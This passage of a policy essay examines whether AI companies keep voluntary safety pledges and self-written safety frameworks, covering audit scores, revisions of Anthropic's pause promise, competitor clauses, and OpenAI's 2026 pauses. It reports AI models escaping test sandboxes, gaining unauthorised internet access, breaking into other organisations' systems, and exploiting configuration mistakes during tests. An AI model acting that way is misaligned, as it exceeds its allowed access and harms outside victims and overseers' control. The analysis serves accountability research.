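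A pledge that fails all four conditions can still do some good. Well-meaning executives will try to keep it, and employees can quote it when they think the company is ignoring it. But the premise is about promises that have become hard to keep, which is when good intentions are least reliable.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the Biden White House on eight voluntary commitments. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated sound and images.

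Some of these promises are specific enough for anyone to check, such as offering rewards for reporting flaws. Others are so broad that almost any company could claim to have kept them, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so it did not cover a company's new model if it was only as dangerous as its strongest rival's. The September version instead compared each new model with the same company's best existing one.

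The pledge did worse on the other conditions. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House set up no way to monitor the companies. There was also no penalty for a breach. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, but nothing stopped them from leaving earlier. Voluntary status did have one small advantage, since nobody undid the companies' promises after the change of government that ended Biden's executive order on AI.

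### What the companies could show for it

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to check whether companies had kept these commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on wording taken directly from the text. One indicator is whether a company lets only relevant staff access its model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

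The researchers scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators. A company received one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. The researchers considered only what companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, and all four discussed their disagreements.

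The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Some of those ten mostly do not develop their own models, so parts of the pledge did not suit them well.

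The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, two other companies met one, and 11 met none. The companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them received full marks because they did not make models that produce sound or images. The other half averaged 84%.

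These scores measure disclosure, which may differ from conduct. With one exception, the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence that they had kept their promises. A company may guard its weights carefully and say nothing about it, because describing its defences could help a thief. Meta's zero is especially hard to interpret, because the pledge covered unreleased weights and Meta was then releasing the weights of its main models.

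Secrecy is a much less plausible explanation for the second-worst result, an average of 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eight companies scored zero. A company that offers such rewards wants people to know about them, so a lack of public evidence probably means it offered no reward or a very limited one. The scores can also be too generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

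The two scorers gave the same score in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76%. They would have agreed about half the time by tossing coins, so their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Vague wording was one of the main reasons they disagreed. If two careful researchers with the same documents often cannot agree on whether a company has kept its word, a court would have trouble deciding too.

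*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites similar results as evidence that companies have fulfilled their voluntary commitments inconsistently. A safer conclusion is that companies have publicly shown they did about half of what they promised. The study also cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because companies might have done much of this anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing a pledge, partly to answer this question.

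Most of the 2023 promises were also fairly easy to keep. None required a company to hold back a profitable model because it was too dangerous. An average of about half is disappointing for easy promises, but it is only indirect evidence about whether companies would keep harder ones.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies made a potentially very expensive promise when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each agreed to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable. In extreme cases, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds (quoted in Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

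The Seoul promise specifies what a company must do but not when. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so it could set them high enough, or judge its models leniently enough, that the promise never restricted it. Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model in 2026 is consistent with the promise, but no outsider could have used the promise to force that decision or to stop the company from reversing it.

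The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework that includes these thresholds. This promise is much easier to check. MLex (2025) reported that they were expected to share their work before the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025. Ten months later, in December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to the updated version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, an independent evaluator.

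METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. The other two were partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both would raise the number of signatories with a published policy to 14.

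A defender of voluntary pledges can point out that the 12 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the companies whose models worry people most. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, after the pledge, so it may well have prompted some of them. But publishing a document is much easier than giving up a model. If two in five signatories missed even this promise without an obvious penalty, the pledge gives little reason to expect that they would keep the harder promise to give up a model.

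Companies also sometimes left expensive promises out of the frameworks they published. Of the 12 frameworks METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting a model's release and eight for halting its development, but only six contained both. Even these conditions may be hard to enforce, since Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the commitments too vague for anyone to tell reliably whether companies had kept them.

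The frameworks also fail the fourth condition, because the companies that write them can change them. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic explained that it is difficult for one company to pause while others continue. That may be a good reason to change the policy, but a binding promise is meant to withstand that kind of competitive pressure.

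### The accord of September 2026

The newest pledge is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Its main author was Mark Zuckerberg, one of the people it was meant to restrain. He proposed the accord and circulated a draft before the White House lunch, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both earlier pledges, had representatives at the lunch but did not sign.

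The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in relation to cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
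2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord is more specific than much of the 2023 pledge, at least about organisation. Outsiders can find out whether a company has an auditor and a board committee, but it is much harder to judge whether its controls are "robust", the word used in the accord. The accord also leaves out the most important part of the Seoul pledge, the promise to stop developing or releasing a model that is too dangerous. The board committee must see that the company fixes problems, but the company could release the model before fixing them.

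Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump's AI Accord* identifies other gaps. The accord has no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. It also has no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor, what tests an auditor should run or whether anyone must publish the results. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor, so the audit is still a form of self-governance, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason not to be too critical.

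Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". This is a reasonable description of a promise. It means that a company would do wrong by breaking its word, but not necessarily that it would lose anything. The signatories said they were committed to the measures whether or not a law required them, but they did not agree to any procedure for leaving, so a company could presumably leave whenever it liked.

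Supporters see the loose terms as an advantage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that companies can adapt the measures as the technology changes, and that letting them choose auditors that the government has not licensed avoids the usual problems of licensing. It also sees a weakness, because a new company that had not signed could ignore the accord. That gap matters most when companies are racing one another.

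The accord may also have changed less than it seemed to at the signing ceremony. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. The 2023 pledge, for example, included outside testing.

The companies and the government have since added dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each should have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date (Reuters, *US administration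 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

These dates bring the pledges closer to meeting the first condition. On 1 January anyone will be able to ask a company whether it has hired an auditor and expect a yes or no. But each company will write the standards it is audited against, and it doesn't have to finish them until a month after it hires the auditor. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the deadlines had passed when the task force met, so the signatories had made more detailed promises but did not yet have a record of keeping them.

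### Whether a court could enforce a public promise

Some supporters argue that a pledge does not need its own penalties because the law already punishes companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, could act against a company that breaks its public commitments. If so, the law would supply the third condition, which the companies left out.

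Privacy offers a precedent for voluntary promises that eventually became expensive to break. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' data, and Facebook settled by accepting a legal order that restricted what it could do. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was "material", meaning likely to affect what consumers chose or did. The agency set out this test in a 1983 policy statement. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that consumers suffered harm.

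Suppose a signatory tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, when it has not hired one. The FTC would have a strong case, because the claim is false and a business that lets the company's AI agents into its computer systems could easily have relied on it. The case would be much weaker against a company that hired a friendly auditor and called its modest controls robust, since the FTC would first have to establish what "robust" meant to a reasonable customer.

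The penalty would also come late. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order against the conduct and seek fines if the company violates the order, which is why nearly eight years passed between the first accusation against Facebook and the $5 billion payment. Even an immediate and certain penalty of that size would not persuade the company in the example to give up $15 billion. An order also cannot undo the release of a dangerous model that people have already used or copied.

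Securities law protects investors rather than customers. Under its main anti-fraud rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must prove that a company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. Investors who sue for damages must also prove that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

A broken promise often fails this test, because breaking a promise later does not make it false when it was made. The SEC would need evidence that the company never intended to keep its word, or knew at the time that it could not. If executives sincerely promised in September to delay dangerous models, then gave in to competition the following March, they did not lie in September. Yet this kind of broken promise matters most for the third premise. Courts also tend to treat broad statements such as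 "safety is our priority" as too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

The investors may not have lost money either. If a company launches early by breaking a safety promise, its share price may well rise, at least until something goes wrong. Securities law is more useful against false reports about what a company has already done. Now that Anthropic has listed its shares, for example, it would take a serious legal risk by inventing a successful audit in a report to investors.

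Both laws therefore enforce honesty better than caution. A company can usually avoid a charge of deception by announcing a policy change before acting on it, which leaves the fourth condition unmet. The laws also give lawyers a reason to keep promises vague, since a specific promise is easier to use against the company that made it.

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have brought a case over a breach of any of the three pledges. The closest cases are the state lawsuits against OpenAI, which include claims that it exaggerated ChatGPT's safety. They mostly concern what the company told its users, not what it promised the White House or the Seoul summit. In 2024 the SEC charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with overstating their use of AI, and they paid a total of $400,000 to settle. Those charges concerned claims about what the firms were already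 doing rather than promises about future conduct.

Duball reports that a private lawsuit over OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face relies on a law against unauthorised access to computers, so the plaintiffs do not need to prove a broken promise. He also notes that Trump, when naming the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, mentioned the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

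The government could punish a company in less formal ways. The Cato Institute notes that the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic's models, and warns that the accord doesn't limit which sanctions officials may use or when. Such power could frighten a company. But if officials can punish a company that has kept its promises and spare one that has broken them, the safest course for a company is to stay on good terms with the officials.

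The accord could have more effect in lawsuits over accidents. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might come to treat the accord's measures as the industry's standard practice. A company that had skipped the audits its rivals carried out would then find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care, even if it had never signed. Victims would not have to prove anyone had lied to them, but they would still have to show that the company's model caused the harm. A court would also have to decide how good an audit must be, which the signatories have so far decided for themselves.

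## Safety frameworks that companies write and can rewrite

The Seoul pledge left the details to the safety frameworks that the companies then wrote for themselves. A framework is usually much more specific than a pledge, but the company can revise it alone.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A framework consists mainly of if-then rules. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing the model, or sometimes before training it further. Each rule needs a threshold that describes the ability, tests to show whether a model has reached it, matching safeguards, and someone to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

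Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, sets one threshold at AI systems that could significantly help people with only a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain filters that block dangerous requests, keep searching for ways around the filters, and protect the models from theft. The other thresholds cover help with entirely new weapons, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

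Every three to six months, Anthropic's staff write a risk report covering the test results, the safeguards and the remaining danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so many informed readers could notice if it were misleading.

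OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, with two thresholds in each area. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development as well. A group of staff reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept its recommendation. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

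Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and runs tests meant to give a warning before a model reaches one. Councils inside Google then approve the response. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind was the only one of 12 companies to cover cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025. The same ability can therefore trigger safeguards at one company but not at its rival.

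### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

In the best-known promise in any of these documents, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause the training of stronger models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. The company called this perhaps the most notable part of its policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model each time the model's "effective compute", a measure of computing power adjusted for better training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the tests to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before its next test without reaching that level. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training.

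The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In a footnote, Anthropic added that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own to do so. It allowed for one exception, an extreme emergency such as a rogue state racing towards global catastrophe, and said it would consult governments before using this exception.

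The promise changed in two stages:

| Version | What Anthropic promised | What rivals' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | To pause training or delay release if safeguards fell behind | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent ones |
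| 3.0 to 3.4 (since February 2026) | To publish its plans and its assessment of the risk, and to delay only in certain situations | Whether Anthropic has any duty to delay |

The middle versions still sounded strict. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep the risk acceptable. A footnote made an exception in case rivals were careless, but to use it Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

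Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though any company can do that without a policy.

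Anthropic has also dropped its commitment to prepare financially for a pause. This commitment matters more now than it did in 2023, because Anthropic now has to pay for large computing contracts that it can't cancel.

In return, the new policy offers more disclosure. It adds risk reports and a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets it will grade itself against, not hard commitments. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers. In Bovens's terms, outsiders now get more information and more opportunity for debate, but they have lost the clearest standard for judging the company's conduct.

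### The case for changing the rules

Holden Karnofsky, a long-time funder of AI safety research, gave the best defence of revisable frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own. He is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argues that companies should develop safety rules as they develop software, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it.

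Karnofsky compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators can estimate the chance of an accident because they are concerned with a limited set of events that could damage a reactor core. AI could cause many different kinds of harm, and nobody can study the systems that would cause the worst harm because they do not exist yet. Mature risk management might take decades to develop. Karnofsky argues that waiting for it before regulating would leave the public exposed and that halting AI until then would be unrealistic, so he prefers rough rules that companies can try immediately. He therefore suggests that critics pay less attention to a framework's lack of rigour and more to how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it left open.

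Anthropic's early experience supports him. Its first policy required tests at least every three months, but the company found that this pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality, so it changed the interval to six months. The sixfold margin was also beyond the science of the time, because Anthropic could not predict with confidence how much more computing power would make a model dangerous. Keeping these rules would have produced paperwork and false precision.

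Strict rules can also distort the tests. If a company would have to stop training new models for years after finding that a model had crossed a threshold, the people who run the tests will be under great pressure not to find that. A milder consequence makes it easier to report the result honestly. But another remedy is to keep the strict consequence and give the tests to people whose jobs and shares do not depend on the result.

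### The objection from timing

The comparison with software is imperfect because companies get less feedback on safety rules. When a company releases a bad product, customers complain or leave, so the company learns quickly. A safety rule protects people who may never have heard of it, against events that may happen only once. The company also benefits from loosening the rule.

Another weakness of a framework is that the company can rewrite it on its own. The company can therefore change a rule just as the rule is about to cost it money. Three changes in 2025 show how close the timing can be.

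In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before training models that needed the third. It dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May it switched on third-level safeguards for the first time and narrowed their security standard, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic said the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users tricking a public model, not from theft by a few employees.

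The third case, xAI's, is worse. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues report exceeded those thresholds in cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

Anthropic's explanations are plausible, and it logged each change and gave its reasons, so outsiders can dispute them. It also made the February 2026 rewrite before the old rule had forced a pause. But the company expected the conflict and removed the obligation first. For someone relying on the promise, the result is much the same as if it had waited until a pause was due and then dropped the rule.

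A company can leave its safety rules open to revision and still rule out last-minute changes. The US Constitution lets Congress change its members' pay, but a change takes effect only after the next election. A company could similarly promise that a weaker safety rule would not apply to any model already in training. It could then correct its mistakes as fast as Karnofsky wants, but it could not weaken a rule to help release a model that was almost ready. Anthropic's policy instead allows the company to publish a change on the day it takes effect. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, but does not need the trust's consent.

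Not every late revision weakens a rule. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said it was applying tougher safeguards than before. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document the safety of each major training run before continuing it. OpenAI still hoped to build towards "safety cases", which are structured arguments backed by evidence, and by November it said it had introduced them.

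Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to have frameworks and to forgive their early faults, but it gives the public little reason to rely on one. The more freely a company can improve its rules, the less anyone can use them to predict what the company will do next year.

### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a company weigh or relax its safeguards based on what rivals have done. In the race described earlier, delay was worthwhile only if both companies waited, so it seems reasonable for a company to promise caution only if others are cautious too.

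All three leading companies have adopted some version of this idea. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

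Anthropic has the most detailed clause. It will delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

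If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but might not delay.

These commitments don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it is not obliged to. The second commitment does not bind Anthropic if even one other company is reckless, or if it lacks good evidence about what the others are doing. Such evidence will often be missing because companies guard their secrets.

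If two companies each promise to be careful if the other is, they can keep their promises by both being careful or both being reckless. The outcome depends on what each assumes when it cannot see what the other is doing. Anthropic's clause requires strong evidence that others are being careful before its own duty to be careful begins, so uncertainty favours going ahead. If the duty instead applied until there was strong evidence of a rival's recklessness, uncertainty would favour waiting.

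Standards can also slip gradually when companies judge their models' risks against those of rivals. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the most dangerous one on the market, the accepted risk can more than double in eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), even though no single increase is large. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening. OpenAI's check on the overall danger is partly a defence against it. Anthropic's defence is to promise to state when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

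Under an unusual Anthropic rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve a risk report by themselves if a comparison with rivals' risks plays a major role in the company's decision to go ahead. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve it. In such cases, the report must also describe what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

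This gives the trustees something close to a veto over the most tempting excuse in a race. It is also easier to use than their power to replace directors, since they only have to withhold approval. But the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the comparison played a "major" role, and the executives could present the same decision as resting mainly on the model's own safety. The veto also applies to a report that comes out every few months, not to each release, and the board could remove the veto from the policy without the trustees' agreement.

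### How outsiders grade the frameworks

The most detailed assessment of these documents is by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They drew 65 criteria from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored the frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% on each. One criterion, for example, was whether the company defines the greatest risk it will accept. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

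Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta received 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for risk.

A young industry can be expected to do badly by the standards of nuclear power, so the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that much of the gap comes from companies' choices rather than immature science. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also picks up any that the researchers overestimated. The gap was widest in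 governance, where companies can borrow established methods from other industries without waiting for better ways to test AI.

The scores measure what companies have written, so a careless company with a good drafting team can outscore a careful one that writes little. SaferAI also helped write the framework that came third, from the Emirati company G42. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which still contained the stricter promise. The new version would presumably lose marks for removing that promise and gain some for outside review.

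The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The edition that Stelling and colleagues discuss used 33 indicators in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or lower. The index places Google DeepMind well above Meta, as does another rating, AI Lab Watch, which gave them 20% and 5%. Yet Meta's written framework scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's, so the quality of a company's framework is a poor guide to the rest of its safety work. Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks may be more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account.

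### Mythos and the limits of the text

The better test of a framework is what a company does when caution hurts its business. Anthropic's decision to restrict its Mythos model in 2026 is the leading example in the companies' favor. Anthropic gave up revenue from selling the model to the public and gave rivals time to catch up. The loss is hard to estimate because selected partners could still use the model, and restricting it brought Anthropic publicity and spared it the lawsuits that might have followed a wave of computer break-ins.

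Anthropic's framework does not seem to have required this decision, because none of its four thresholds concerns the ability to find flaws in software. The decision is evidence of the executives' good judgment, and it supports the view that people inside a company can see a danger first and act on it. But it is not evidence that the framework works, because different executives could have released the model without breaking the framework's rules.

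Nobody outside Anthropic had a clear right to insist on the restriction. The trustees could have acted only by replacing directors. The federal government might have used export controls to stop a release, but Anthropic's policy gave the government no part in the decision.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its most important work twice in 2026. The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant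 costs and delays to research, and that new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety.

This time the framework did bear on the decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 text, the company should halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had found only that Astra "may" be at that level, and it continued smaller training runs to test its safeguards. Whether it fully complied depends on how one reads the rule, but it clearly took some action and gave something up to do so.

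The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model in training exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has since built a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow releases, and cites the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as another example.

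The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At the earlier example's rate of $20 billion for six months of delay, they would have cost a little under $3 billion. A company might accept that cost for commercial reasons alone, particularly in August, when it had just suffered an embarrassing public failure and faced possible lawsuits. The September pause is better evidence of caution for its own sake because it followed a near miss rather than a public disaster.

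The pauses are also relevant to Anthropic's reason for giving up its promise. OpenAI slowed down while Meta, a major rival, was speeding up (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). A company can evidently pause alone for a few weeks and remain a leader. Nobody has yet shown that one could do so for a year, and Anthropic's argument is mainly about pauses that long.

OpenAI made both decisions itself. The foundation's safety committee could have blocked a release, but its role in training is less clear because OpenAI says only that the committee may oversee the company's judgments at each stage. No outside authority appears to have had the power to order either pause or to stop OpenAI from ending it early.

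### The report that understated the acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, at twice the speed it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

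Anthropic has clarified or revised this threshold twice since February 2026. Under the July version, steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect a self-reinforcing process, and steady progress is weak evidence of one.

In August Anthropic published a risk report. In November METR, which had seen internal data, concluded that the report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Five days later, in the documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. As the policy allows, it based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed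 in current ones.

A defender can fairly say that the system worked, since Anthropic let METR examine its data, METR published an unwelcome finding, and the company soon announced that it had crossed a line it had set for itself. But METR had access only because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also had no power to make the company correct its report. Some of the pressure on Anthropic may also have come from securities law, since it was about to sell shares.

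Crossing the line has had only minor consequences for Anthropic so far. It must now obtain an outside review whenever a risk report on such models leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Its plan also calls for ambitious security research and much closer monitoring of its own AI development. It does not have to delay anything unless it is clearly ahead of its competitors or all of them have contained the risk. The 2023 policy would have required a pause if Anthropic crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards.

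### Late and missing reports

Companies have also failed to meet obligations that are much easier to meet. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, after many people had begun using it. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying that the model was not at the frontier.

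Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found smaller lapses. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is believable. Outsiders could recognise the delay as a breach only because the old policy set a fixed interval between tests. They could not identify a breach this way under a policy that requires a "strong argument" that a model is safe but sets no deadline.

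Publishing a report on time is a tiny burden compared with holding back a model, so these failures are hard to blame on competition. They seem more likely to have happened because publishing was a low priority and there was no penalty for failing to do it. At the time, nobody outside the companies could have made them publish. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that what would count as a violation is still unclear.

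## Whether companies report their own failures

A failure whose only traces are in a company's own records is much harder for outsiders to notice than a missing model card. The fourth premise of the case for relying on companies is that such failures still come to light and that the companies then correct them. There is now some evidence on both points, because in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems.

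### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not, because of luck or a safeguard. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet.

Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills on a computer that should be sealed off from the internet, but someone has left a connection open. The open connection is a hazard. If the model goes online and a monitor stops it before it enters anyone's system, the company has had a near miss. If the model breaks into a stranger's database, that is an incident.

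The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI events that uses only two of these three terms, "incident" and "hazard", as in its *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). A near miss would presumably count as a hazard.

Near misses are worth reporting because they often have the same causes as incidents and leave time to fix those causes. They are also easy to leave unreported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an August 2026 search of the records of the company's recent internal tests, which found that models had made use of several configuration mistakes without getting into anyone else's systems. Nobody outside the company could have known about these events, because they had no outside victims.

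### What companies must report by law

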